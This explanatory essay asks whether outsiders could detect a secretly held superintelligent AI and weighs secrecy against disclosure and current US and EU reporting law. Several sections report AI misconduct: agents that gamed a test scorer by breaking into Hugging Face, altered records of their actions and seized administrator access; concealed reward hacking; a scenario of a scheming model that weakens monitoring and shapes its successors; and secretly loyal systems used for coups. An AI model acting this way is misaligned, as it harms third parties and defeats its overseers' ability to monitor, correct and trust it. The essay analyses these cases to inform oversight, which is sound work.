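Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) that real interest rates (rates after inflation) on long-term bonds should rise if investors expect AI to transform the world. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know. People who expect to be either much richer or dead in ten years have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them higher interest.

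A simple version of the economics is

r = ρ + γg + δ

Here *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, *g* is the growth they expect in consumption, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. The number γ measures how much people want to even out their spending between richer and poorer years. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, expected growth at 2% and no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3%. It rises to 11% if people expect 10% growth, and to 8% if they still expect 2% growth but see a 5% chance of extinction each year.

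Long-term real rates in early 2023 were far below such levels, so Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets didn't expect transformative AI, whether helpful or disastrous, within about 30 years. Their argument is attractive because it covers both outcomes and because investors lose a lot of money when they are wrong about interest rates.

But interest rates may not reflect expectations of superintelligence. If workers expect AI to take their jobs, they may save more, which pushes rates down. If a few shareholders get most of the gains, the average growth rate is a poor guide to what most savers expect for themselves. Government deficits, inflation fears and the AI building boom also move rates. Epoch AI expected investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. So much demand for capital could push rates up even if nobody expected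 superintelligence.

Evidence from actual AI launches doesn't fit the simple prediction either. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, studied American bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means investors lowered their expectations of growth or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely. The sample of releases was small, but someone watching for a sharp rise in rates would not have detected any of them.

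A more basic problem is that bond prices reflect what investors believe, and in a quiet transition almost no investors would know. A few hundred insiders couldn't shift the market for US government debt with their own savings. Rising interest rates could show that the public had come to expect transformative AI, but they are unlikely to reveal a system the public hasn't heard of.

### Share prices and bets

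A single company's value should respond faster, because fewer people would have to learn the secret. But a company that holds back its best model may look weak. When Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came out in October, prediction markets lowered the company's implied value by about 4%, as Mowshowitz notes. The fall was small because traders already knew about the company's rough patch. They didn't yet know about the stronger Model 4. (Bitcoin's collapse in December was similar in one respect, since the steepest losses came after the government's warning and not when the companies made their discoveries.)

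Insiders sometimes trade on what they know. *Wired* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets such as Polymarket, where people bet on future events. The financial data company Unusual Whales had found many suspicious bets on OpenAI's plans. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 accounts with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. One Polymarket trader did so well on questions about Google, including the release date of Gemini 3, that others suspected inside knowledge.

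Such bets can reveal a launch hours or days early. They are much less useful for detecting a system that nobody plans to launch, because a bet needs an outcome that both sides can check. Traders can check whether OpenAI released a browser this month, but they can't check whether it is hiding a superintelligent system unless someone exposes it, and they could wait years to be paid.

Insiders could instead buy shares in the company, or in chipmakers and power suppliers that would benefit. But those share prices move every day on ordinary AI news, and a few employees' purchases would be almost impossible to pick out.

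### Discoveries nobody can explain

A company would gain little from a superintelligent system it never used, and using it leaves traces. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 revealed strong unreleased models only because the companies published the proofs. A secretive company would more likely sell what its system produced and credit its staff.

A company's success can go unexplained for a long time. The Medallion fund, run by mathematicians at the investment firm Renaissance Technologies, earned about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, and its competitors never worked out exactly how. The fund was well known, though, and its success was only in trading. If a hidden AI system had similar success in finance alone, people would probably suspect a clever trading method. But if one company had similar success in medicine, engineering and finance at once, that would be much harder to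 explain without a very capable AI system.

#### Sudden patches

A company that used a hidden model to find security flaws might also cause a burst of software updates. Updates are public, and both experts and attackers study them closely. In the Epoch AI test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, used Firefox fixes that hadn't yet reached users to work out how to attack six versions, for about $1,000 each.

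A software update shows that somebody found a flaw, but not necessarily how. Anyone who noticed the fix for the old OpenBSD flaw before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview could reasonably have thought a patient human found it. By the end of the year, many public models could find serious flaws, so a burst of fixes was even weaker evidence of a hidden model. An urgent fix for a type of flaw that no public model could find would still be informative, and so would an unexplained order to replace a whole class of encryption.

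#### Sudden silence

In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through foreign journals and noticed that leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing about nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. He was right, but he couldn't tell from the silence how far the work had got.

His method works best when people normally publish. AI companies already keep many of their most valuable methods secret, so a drop in papers would be hard to notice and could be put down to commercial caution. For example, Safe Superintelligence's long silence is weak evidence either way about whether it has a strong model.

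Changes in hiring might be easier to see. A company that had automated its research could stop recruiting junior researchers, move people between teams, or suddenly hire security guards and officials with clearances. Each of these has ordinary causes, but if they happened together within a few weeks, they would deserve attention, particularly if staff who used to talk about their work all stopped.

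### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Some people wondered whether AI was involved, because of what they had been hearing about unreleased models.

The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages. Microsoft said AI hadn't caused its own. But there was an indirect connection, because organisations were hurrying to patch flaws that AI had found, and hurried patches can break things. The US director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on such patching.

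So AI probably did contribute to at least one of the failures, though not in the way a frightened reader might imagine. Someone outside who sees only a frozen screen may not be able to tell whether a rogue system, a foreign attack or a badly tested update caused it.

How much a cluster of outages should change someone's mind depends on how often such clusters happen anyway. Suppose someone thinks there is a 2% chance that a hidden superintelligence exists, and that a cluster this bad happens in one month out of ten if it doesn't exist and two months out of ten if it does. Seeing the cluster raises the estimate only to about 4%. Large computer systems fail often enough that outages alone will rarely be good evidence, and people who treat every failure as a sign of superintelligence will be easier to ignore when they have better evidence.

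### Which signs would come in time?

How quickly evidence can be interpreted matters as much as how strong it is. If a company went from human-level AI to superintelligence in six months, a sign that took a year to interpret would be understood only after superintelligence had arrived.

| Sign | Does it reveal a powerful system? | Does it reveal its ability? | When outsiders could use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
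| New data centres and chip sales | No, only the capacity to run one | No | Often a year or more beforehand |
| A published breakdown of computing use | Possibly, if AI-driven research jumps | Barely | Within weeks, if companies publish regularly |
| Quarterly accounts | Weakly | No | About six weeks to four months after the spending |
| Interest rates and share prices | Only if investors already suspect one | No | Mostly after other news |
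| Suspicious bets | Sometimes, if a launch is near | No | Hours or days before the launch |
| Published results that anyone can check | Yes | Yes, in that field | As soon as the company publishes |
| Unexplained successes and urgent patches | Weakly, unless they span many fields | Roughly | Perhaps months, but often only in hindsight |
| Silence and changes in hiring | Weakly | No | Mostly in hindsight |

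The signs most likely to reveal superintelligence to outsiders within a few months are regular figures on how companies use their chips and strong results in several unrelated fields. A secretive company can withhold both. It can't easily hide its data centres, but the public could learn from them only which companies to watch. Any further warning would probably have to come from an insider or from someone with the right to inspect the company.

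## What are the dangers of secrecy, and what is the case for it?

Secrecy about a very capable AI system keeps out most of the people who could notice that the system is unsafe or that its owners are misusing it. Secrecy also hinders thieves, criminals and rivals, and gives defenders time to prepare. Both can be true because the danger and the benefits often come from withholding different information. The public could know what a system can do, and who uses it for what, without learning how to build one.

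### A model that helps to build its successors

Stix and colleagues describe two ways in which internal deployment could go badly wrong if nobody outside the company checks it. One of them starts with misalignment:

1. A developer trains a model that ends up with unintended aims, perhaps because training rewarded slightly the wrong behaviour.
2. The model schemes, which means that it pursues those aims covertly while appearing to cooperate.
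3. The developer sees good results, puts the model to work on AI research, and gives it more computing power and more freedom.
4. The model alters the training of later models so that they share its aims, and weakens the monitoring and safety research that might expose it.
5. Each new model takes over the research before anyone has examined it properly. By the time somebody notices, copies may be running all over the company, and the developer may be unable to regain control.

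A model could learn to seek power without being malicious and without anyone wanting it to. Almost any ambitious goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, an idea called instrumental convergence. In one example, a developer tells a model to improve AI research. The model cuts training costs to a third, so the developer trusts it with bigger projects. Then ethics reviews, legal questions and people who want to change its goal slow it down. Whenever the model gets round one of these obstacles, it does better at its task, which reinforces the habit.

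Faster progress leaves less time to catch the problem. Stix and colleagues suppose that AI help raises a company's yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency from threefold to ninefold. Since 9 is 3 × 3, the company makes two ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one. (They call this tripling the rate of progress, but the speed only doubles.) This was hypothetical when they wrote it in 2025, but a year later METR estimated that Anthropic's overall progress had roughly doubled in speed.

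Step 4 is probably the weakest. A misaligned model that wanted successors with its own aims would have the same problem as its developers, because nobody knows how to give a neural network exactly the aims they want. A model that cares only about its current task also has no reason to care what its successors want.

But a model might pass on its traits unintentionally. In a 2025 experiment, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues used a model that preferred owls to generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect appeared when both models started from the same base model, and a preference for owls is very different from a plan to deceive its developers. Still, AI companies increasingly train new models on material written by older ones, so this kind of transfer is a realistic concern.

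If a company released a misaligned model, thousands of outsiders would have a chance to notice the problem, though the release wouldn't fix the model and could itself do harm. If the company replaces the model before releasing it, only its staff and any testers it invites have that chance.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI calls the break-in the most severe activity of this kind it has found from its models. The main driver was a "highly capable, internal-only research model". The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on public sale the same week.

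*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how the test went wrong. Some of the test's problems may have been impossible to solve. OpenAI had given the models weaker safeguards than its products have, and let some of them reason for far longer than the products allow. About 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

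OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate. They found that the agents could already produce answers without solving the problems as intended. The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers. The agents also altered records of what they had done.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, some of which belonged to a security monitoring tool.

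| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An agent used the message board, and some agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw both |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
| 8 to 13 July | The agents attacked Hugging Face | It didn't know about the attack |
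| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | It didn't know that its own agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe | Still nothing about its own role |
| 19 to 20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to the evidence | It learned that its agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public | The main facts |

A rule that developers must test models before release would not have prevented this, because it happened during such a test. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* had argued in January 2025 that an AI model can harm outsiders while its developer is still training it or using it internally. A thief could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or it could pursue aims of its own. Testing just before release makes sense for cars and toys, METR argued, because the main danger is to the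 buyer.

The incident also matched several parts of Apollo's scenario. In some training runs, OpenAI had accidentally rewarded agents for exploiting flaws in their environment, and the agents concealed what they were doing. In a separate test, another internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to give itself administrator access. But the agents seem to have been pursuing a good score, and there is no sign that they tried to influence the training of later models. The intrusion is strong evidence that an unreleased model can do harm, but much weaker evidence that one would build successors like itself.

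Deliberate secrecy played only a small part. OpenAI couldn't have told the public in the week of the attack, because it didn't know its model was responsible. Hugging Face had worked out that the attacker was an autonomous AI agent, but not which model it used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A public list of the strongest models under test might have given Hugging Face a suspect sooner, but better monitoring at OpenAI would have helped much more. The public found out quickly because the victim was a technology company that could detect the attack and was willing to announce it.

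### A few people with decisive power

In the other scenario, the AI system is obedient and the danger comes from the people who control it. Stix and colleagues describe a company that automates its research and improves its models mainly through better software. It needs few extra chips, so outsiders see no new data centers. Its internal models become better than the best humans at hacking, persuasion and military planning, while its public products remain much weaker. The company now has abilities that normally belong to states, and no court, legislature or regulator knows about them.

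The company's leaders might gain power without planning to, by selling advice and services to the government until officials couldn't manage without them. Stix and colleagues also imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to the newest system, who start with harmless uses and gradually turn to personal ones. Because the system could do the work, they would need almost no human helpers, who might refuse to take part or leak the plan.

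*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes this danger in detail. So far, anyone seizing power by force has needed many people to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take over in Moscow, but members of an elite unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check in three ways.

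A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only one person. Nobody would then be left to refuse an illegal order. Developers could train the systems to refuse such orders, but this protects the public only if the leader can't have them retrained.

**Secret loyalties.** The people who build a system could train it to serve them covertly. It might pass every security test, be deployed in the army or the civil service, and act for its builders when it got the chance. If it also did AI research, it could give later systems the same loyalty. This is the same as step 4 of the misalignment scenario, except that a person chose the hidden aim.

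Secrecy could give a small group abilities that nobody else can match. A company with enough chips to run half a million AI researchers could use the same chips to run half a million hackers or political strategists. If rivals and the rest of the government had similar systems, they could defend themselves.

Of the three, exclusive access depends most on secrecy, because rivals who don't know about a capability can't prepare for it or demand a share. A product that millions of people use could contain a secret loyalty, and finding it would take skilled auditors with access to the training data. A government could hardly replace its army unnoticed, so people would have some time to object.

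There are good reasons to doubt that this could happen soon. Armies still consist mostly of people, so a company couldn't occupy a capital city even if it could hack any computer. The leading AI companies are also close in capability, so none is likely to have exclusive access to the most advanced systems for long. But a very fast intelligence explosion could turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one, and armies are buying more autonomous weapons. The risk is much higher if such an explosion happens and armies keep buying these weapons.

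The two scenarios could also combine. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that a person who used AI to seize power would have to trust the AI with that power and couldn't easily use humans to control it. A misaligned system that had seemed obedient could then take over from its owner.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers share the strongest models with several institutions, though not with everyone. Developers would also let auditors look for secret loyalties and set rules that bind even the most senior staff. Governments would buy critical systems from more than one supplier.

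### Too few people looking

In his AI Futures Project essay, Kokotajlo argues against secrecy on safety grounds. Some alignment failures are easy to notice and fix, but others lead the system to stop people from noticing or fixing them. Once a system is more capable than its developers, a single failure of the second kind could be catastrophic. He expects at least a few of these in a hurried and mostly automated project, and the few dozen people in his scenario would have to find them all.

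The executives and officials in charge would have many other decisions to make at the same time. The military would want help with the next war, the lawyers with lawsuits, and the security team with finding out which employees were leaking. Someone might propose a redesign that made the system's thoughts easier to monitor, but it would take time and money and make the system less capable. The people deciding whether to pay for it would have spent years trying to get ahead of their rivals.

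A defender of secrecy could point out that small, secret groups sometimes judge dangers correctly. Before the first atomic test, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they correctly calculated that it wouldn't. But they knew the relevant physics. Kokotajlo compares AI with SpaceX's rockets, which kept exploding in tests even though engineers had excellent theories and detailed simulations. Nobody has a comparable theory for predicting what goals a neural network will learn.

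The nuclear programme also made serious mistakes. In 1954, American weapons scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, largely because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Outside reviewers might have missed the error too, but very few people had the chance to catch it.

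The Hugging Face investigation gives some evidence that outsiders help. Many press accounts had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test, and METR and Redwood Research corrected this after reading about 1,300 agent transcripts. OpenAI asked them to cover only one week of events that had begun in May. But OpenAI's own staff had seen early warning signs and failed to act on them, so more observers would help only if someone with authority listened to them.

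Outsiders can also examine a model that the public doesn't know about. Wiblin (2026) describes METR's work in spring 2026 on models that were still secret and used only inside the companies that developed them. This is much better than no outside check, but METR is small and can do this work only when a company invites it.

Kokotajlo's ethical objection to secrecy is mainly about power. Even if the secret system turns out to be safe, a tiny group could use it to take over the government. He hopes they wouldn't, but thinks decent people would be tempted to do less extreme things, such as asking the system how to avoid being tried for their earlier recklessness.

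METR also argues that a company that develops a dangerous model in secret exposes the public to a risk that people don't know about and never agreed to. People can't take simple precautions against a capability they haven't heard of. For example, if they don't know that software can make photorealistic pictures of events that never happened, they won't know to be suspicious of pictures, and a few users with private access can fool them.

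Companies take many risks without asking every citizen, and an elected government can often consent for the public. But if a president learns about a superintelligent system from its owners and keeps it from the legislature, the president's approval is a poor substitute for public consent. People can roughly judge a risk without knowing how the technology works, so a company can seek their consent without publishing its code.

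#### Why Kokotajlo changed his mind

Kokotajlo used to favour secrecy. He thought openness would intensify the race, and that the winner would be someone who neglected safety or used AI aggressively to seize power. He believed the best defence was for good people to reach superintelligence first.

He now thinks the race is happening anyway, and that rivals will go about as fast as they can whether or not a company announces its progress. A serious slowdown would need an international agreement, which is hard to reach if the progress is secret. He also takes the concentration of power more seriously and no longer relies on good people to resist temptation. He says he used to think about openness too simply, as a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

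### The case for secrecy

The best argument for secrecy is that defenders need time. Project Glasswing gave software owners a chance to fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model, and the companies that found the encryption weaknesses withheld their methods for the same reason. In August 2026, more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed an open letter that called this period "the defenders' window", as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* reports.

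Keeping a model secret at first can give defenders time to fix flaws before criminals can exploit them. Suppose a model finds a flaw in a widely used program, owners repair half of the remaining vulnerable machines every two months, and criminals get an equally good model after six months. If only defenders have the model until then, one machine in eight is still vulnerable when the criminals catch up, compared with every machine if the developer releases the model to everyone on the first day. After six months, keeping the model from the public brings little further benefit, because criminals have a substitute.

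Restricted access can also leave defenders out. When OpenAI's agents accidentally attacked Hugging Face, they were running on a model that Hugging Face couldn't get. Hugging Face used a Chinese model on its own machines to fight the intrusion, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, calls the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure. Glasswing had about 50 members, and a list that short will omit most of the organisations that attackers might choose.

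Secrecy can also keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them. ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking, gives some idea of how much ability a delay in release keeps from them. It contains 898 tasks based on real software flaws. In results published in May 2026, Mythos Preview solved 157, GPT-5.5 solved 120 and the older GPT-5.4 solved 54. Most other models solved fewer than 15. Someone limited to GPT-5.4 was therefore much less dangerous than someone with GPT-5.5. But once GPT-5.5 was on sale, withholding Mythos denied attackers only about a quarter of what Mythos could do on this test.

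Delaying release gives software owners time to patch their programs, but no delay is long enough to protect people against every disease that a hostile user might design. A developer might reasonably restrict abilities such as disease design forever. It would still have little reason to hide that they exist, because the public and health officials need to know what to prepare for.

Theft is another reason for caution, because a company can't recover a stolen copy of a model the way it can withdraw the model from sale. METR acknowledges that hiding a model's existence gives it some protection, since thieves won't look for a model they haven't heard of. Secrecy is less effective against foreign intelligence services than against criminals, because intelligence services can spend years inside a company's networks. If Harris and Harris are right about Chinese spying, hiding the model from the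 American public would do little to protect it from China.

#### Would an announcement speed up the race?

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) gives the classic argument that openness can make a race so close that the leader can't slow down for safety without losing its lead. For example, a company that is eight months ahead can spend six months on safety work and still finish first. If publishing its methods cuts the lead to three months, the same work leaves it three months behind.

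Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of openness. Publishing code and scientific insights could make the race more competitive, and publishing capabilities possibly could too. Openness about safety measures and goals looks beneficial. Stix and colleagues raise the possibility that companies might make the race less intense by no longer releasing their best systems or talking about them.

A company's lead makes the world safer only if the company uses it to work on safety. A secretive leader is under less pressure to do so, because nobody outside knows it has time to spare. Secrecy can also make rivals race harder if they assume the leader is further ahead than it is. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and this fear helped drive the US build-up. In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, US intelligence estimated that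 the Soviets had only 10 to 25 of these missiles.

Events after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview partly support Kokotajlo. OpenAI was selling a comparable model within weeks. Training a frontier model takes much longer than that, so OpenAI must have been far along in developing its model before the announcement.

His argument is less convincing for companies that are further behind. American companies don't spy on each other as governments do, so they may learn something new from an announcement. A small competitor could learn which kind of research works and use the news to raise money. Nobody has measured how much such announcements speed up competitors, and this is probably the largest uncertainty in the case for openness about capabilities.

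### Methods, capabilities and use

People who argue about secrecy often have different secrets in mind.

| What is secret | Examples | Best reason to keep it secret | Best reason to disclose it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Methods | A model's weights, training techniques, the details of an attack | Anyone who has them can copy the system or the attack | Outside experts can check the work and find defences |
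| Capabilities | That a system exists, its test results, signs of misalignment | Rivals learn what is possible, and thieves learn whom to target | Experts can look for dangers, and everyone else can prepare |
| Use | Who gives the system orders, and for what purpose | The targets of police and spies would learn about operations | A small group can't quietly use the system to gain power |

The arguments for secrecy based on theft, criminals and repair time are strongest when applied to methods. Apollo's misalignment scenario is mainly an argument against hiding capabilities and safety evidence, and *AI-enabled coups* mainly argues against hiding how AI is used. Someone could accept all of these arguments and conclude that a company should guard its weights closely, publish its test results and let an independent body see how its leaders use the system.

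In August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, which told the public about the Manhattan Project and explained the general science but left out how to build a bomb. Americans could then debate what to do about nuclear weapons. But the Soviet government had the report translated for its own scientists, so even this careful disclosure gave a rival some help.

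The categories also overlap. If Anthropic and OpenAI named the encryption algorithms their models had weakened, they would be describing a capability but also showing hostile cryptographers where to look. They would reveal less by publishing a score for automated AI research, which would let the public know that progress may be about to speed up but give rivals little help in achieving the same result.

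Companies can also delay disclosure or limit it to fewer people. METR compares this with the responsible disclosure of security flaws. A company could tell a regulator about a dangerous ability immediately and tell the public a few months later.

### Kokotajlo's compromise

Kokotajlo's own proposal keeps the methods secret and opens up most of the rest. In his AI Futures Project essay, he suggests that:

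- chief executives publicly promise not to train AGI in secret
- once a model reaches certain benchmark scores, its developer keeps a public leaderboard of its best internal results
- at least 10,000 outside researchers get closely monitored access to every model that the company still uses internally
- the company publishes a safety case, an argument that it isn't endangering the public, and lets employees criticise it online without asking permission.

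He estimates that this would bring between 10 and 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. The 10,000 researchers alone would outnumber a secret team of 30 by more than 300 to one. Most would work on the problem part-time and know less about the system than the secret team, so the gain in useful attention would be smaller, but probably still large.

He accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner. Giving so many people access also brings risks that a leaderboard doesn't. If each researcher used a million tokens a day, the model would produce 10 billion tokens of answers daily. A rival could train its own model on even a small part of that, and would need only a few dishonest researchers to get it.

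Human staff could check a sample. One-thousandth of each day's total is 10 million tokens, or roughly 7.5 million words. At 15,000 words an hour, reading it would take 500 hours, which is a day's work for about 60 full-time employees. A large AI company could easily afford that, but the sample would miss 999 of every 1,000 dangerous exchanges, and automatic monitors would have to catch the rest. The company could reduce both problems by giving researchers smaller allowances and blocking questions about biological weapons.

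A company would also be reluctant to do this alone, because its rivals would learn from its leaderboard and give nothing back. It could also avoid triggering the leaderboard rule by not running the benchmarks. Kokotajlo would like governments to require the disclosures. He admits that he is less confident about these measures than about the dangers they address.

The proposal does least to reveal how AI systems are used. Outside researchers might discover that a model was misaligned or secretly loyal to someone, and employees might mention something suspicious, but none of the measures would routinely show what a chief executive or a president had asked the strongest system to do. The company could keep a record of those orders that its leaders can't edit, and show it to inspectors who don't answer to them.

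## What must companies disclose about models they use only internally?

Companies have to tell the public very little about these models. California requires the largest developers to publish a general policy on the risks of internal use and to send the state a confidential summary of those risks about every three months. New York will require much the same from 1 January 2027. In the European Union, lawyers disagree about how far the law covers a model that its developer hasn't released. A company could obey all of these rules without announcing that it had a superintelligent system.

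### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Its strictest duties apply to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new model, and a large developer must include a summary of its risk assessments. But "deploy" means giving a third party access, so a developer does not have to publish this report for a model it uses only internally.

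Large developers have two duties that concern internal use. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they handle catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The framework describes procedures and needn't mention any particular model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of these risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Only officials who need the information may see the summaries, and the public can't get them through a records request.

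According to an analysis for the California Assembly, lawmakers dropped the bill's requirement to publish risk assessments of internal models and cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic was taking in about $1 million every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Such an incident generally involves a death or injury, or a catastrophe as the law defines it. It can also be a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion. Nobody was hurt and it happened during a test, but the test measured hacking, not deception, and the agents had altered records of what they did.

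SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. If a company's secret system became part of a classified programme, California might stop receiving reports about it.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies much of California's law but is stricter in several ways.

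Developers must send the summaries to a new office in the Department of Financial Services at least every three months, unless the office agrees to a longer interval. They must report a critical incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers must also register with the office and name their main owners.

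The office can write further reporting rules without a new law, and can share the summaries of internal use with other government bodies. California's law lets officials share incident reports and employees' reports, but doesn't mention sharing the summaries.

The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A company that kept its strongest model on the West Coast could probably avoid the act. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) by the think tank AEI.

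### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is supplemented by a Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. The Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market, which seems to leave out internal ones. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain how the Act might cover them anyway:

1. The Act also applies when a company puts an AI system into service, and this includes supplying it for the company's own use.
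2. A model that does useful work inside a company usually has tools and an interface, which make it part of an AI system.
3. Under Recital 97 of the Act, a company that builds its own model into such a system should count as having placed the model on the market.

Recital 97 also contains an exception for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others. But it adds that models with systemic risk, the most powerful class, should always meet their obligations. Recitals only guide how courts read a law, and this one can support arguments both for and against covering models used only internally.

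The argument also depends on where the company uses the system. If employees used it only in San Francisco, the company could argue that it hadn't put anything into service in Europe.

Even if the Act applies, the Commission would learn little about a model's abilities. The Code ties its detailed model reports to a market launch. Kwon and Casper write that for an internal model, regulators mainly get reports of serious incidents and the company's safety framework, which describes its processes at a high level.

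| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Model duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Covers internal use? | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers active in the state | Probably, for use inside the EU |
| What developers report | Risk summaries and critical incidents | The same, plus a registration statement | A safety framework and serious incidents |
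| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
| How often | Every three months or on the developer's own schedule; incidents within 15 days | Every three months or on an agreed schedule; incidents within 72 hours | When the developer judges that risks have changed materially; incidents within 2 to 15 days |
| What the public sees | The framework, and yearly anonymised incident data from 2027 | The framework, a list of developers, and a yearly report from 2028 | Summaries, where they help to reduce the risk |
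| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Only the European fine would hurt a leading company, since 3% of annual turnover is about 11 days of sales.

#### Does the research exemption cover internal tests?

The Commission may soon have to settle this. By mid-October 2026, it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the law doesn't cover such tests because of an exemption for research, according to The Next Web.

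Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market or into service. This exemption seems to fit a hacking test on an unreleased model. But under the same article, it does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so it may not apply here because the agents reached real companies.

The companies could reply that they never meant to test anything in the real world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the instructions in its four cases described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. The Act's definition of real-world testing seems to assume that the developer does it on purpose. OpenAI's position is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale during the attack on Hugging Face.

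Article 2(6) separately exempts systems that a company builds and uses only for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this covers systems such as models that researchers deliberately make deceptive to study them. On their reading, a company that uses AI to speed up its commercial research is developing a product and can't claim the exemption. The Commission could therefore lose the argument about tests and still have power over automated AI research, which matters more for a quiet transition.

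Anthropic's cases also show that a deadline for reporting incidents, even one of 72 hours, doesn't help much if the developer takes months to notice them. One incident dated from January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search had missed some of the transcripts. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

### Models that would slip through

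Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in these laws. The laws don't make clear which internal uses they cover, the required assessments describe systems at a single point in time even though the systems keep changing, and regulators mostly know only what companies choose to tell them.

A company could assess an internal research model in January, then spend February and March training it further on the company's own code and connecting it to more tools. The company decides which changes require a new assessment. If it requires one only when an update raises the model's score on a key test by at least 5%, eight weekly updates that each raise the score by 4% would not trigger one, even though together they raise it by 37%. The company could then send California a summary of the January assessment without breaking any rule.

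Faster research makes this worse, because more progress fits between two quarterly summaries.

The revenue threshold leaves another gap. Safe Superintelligence, whose only intended product is superintelligence, raised billions of dollars while it had no revenue. If it trained a model above California's computing threshold, it would have to report critical incidents, but unlike companies above the revenue threshold, it wouldn't have to publish a framework or send summaries about internal use.

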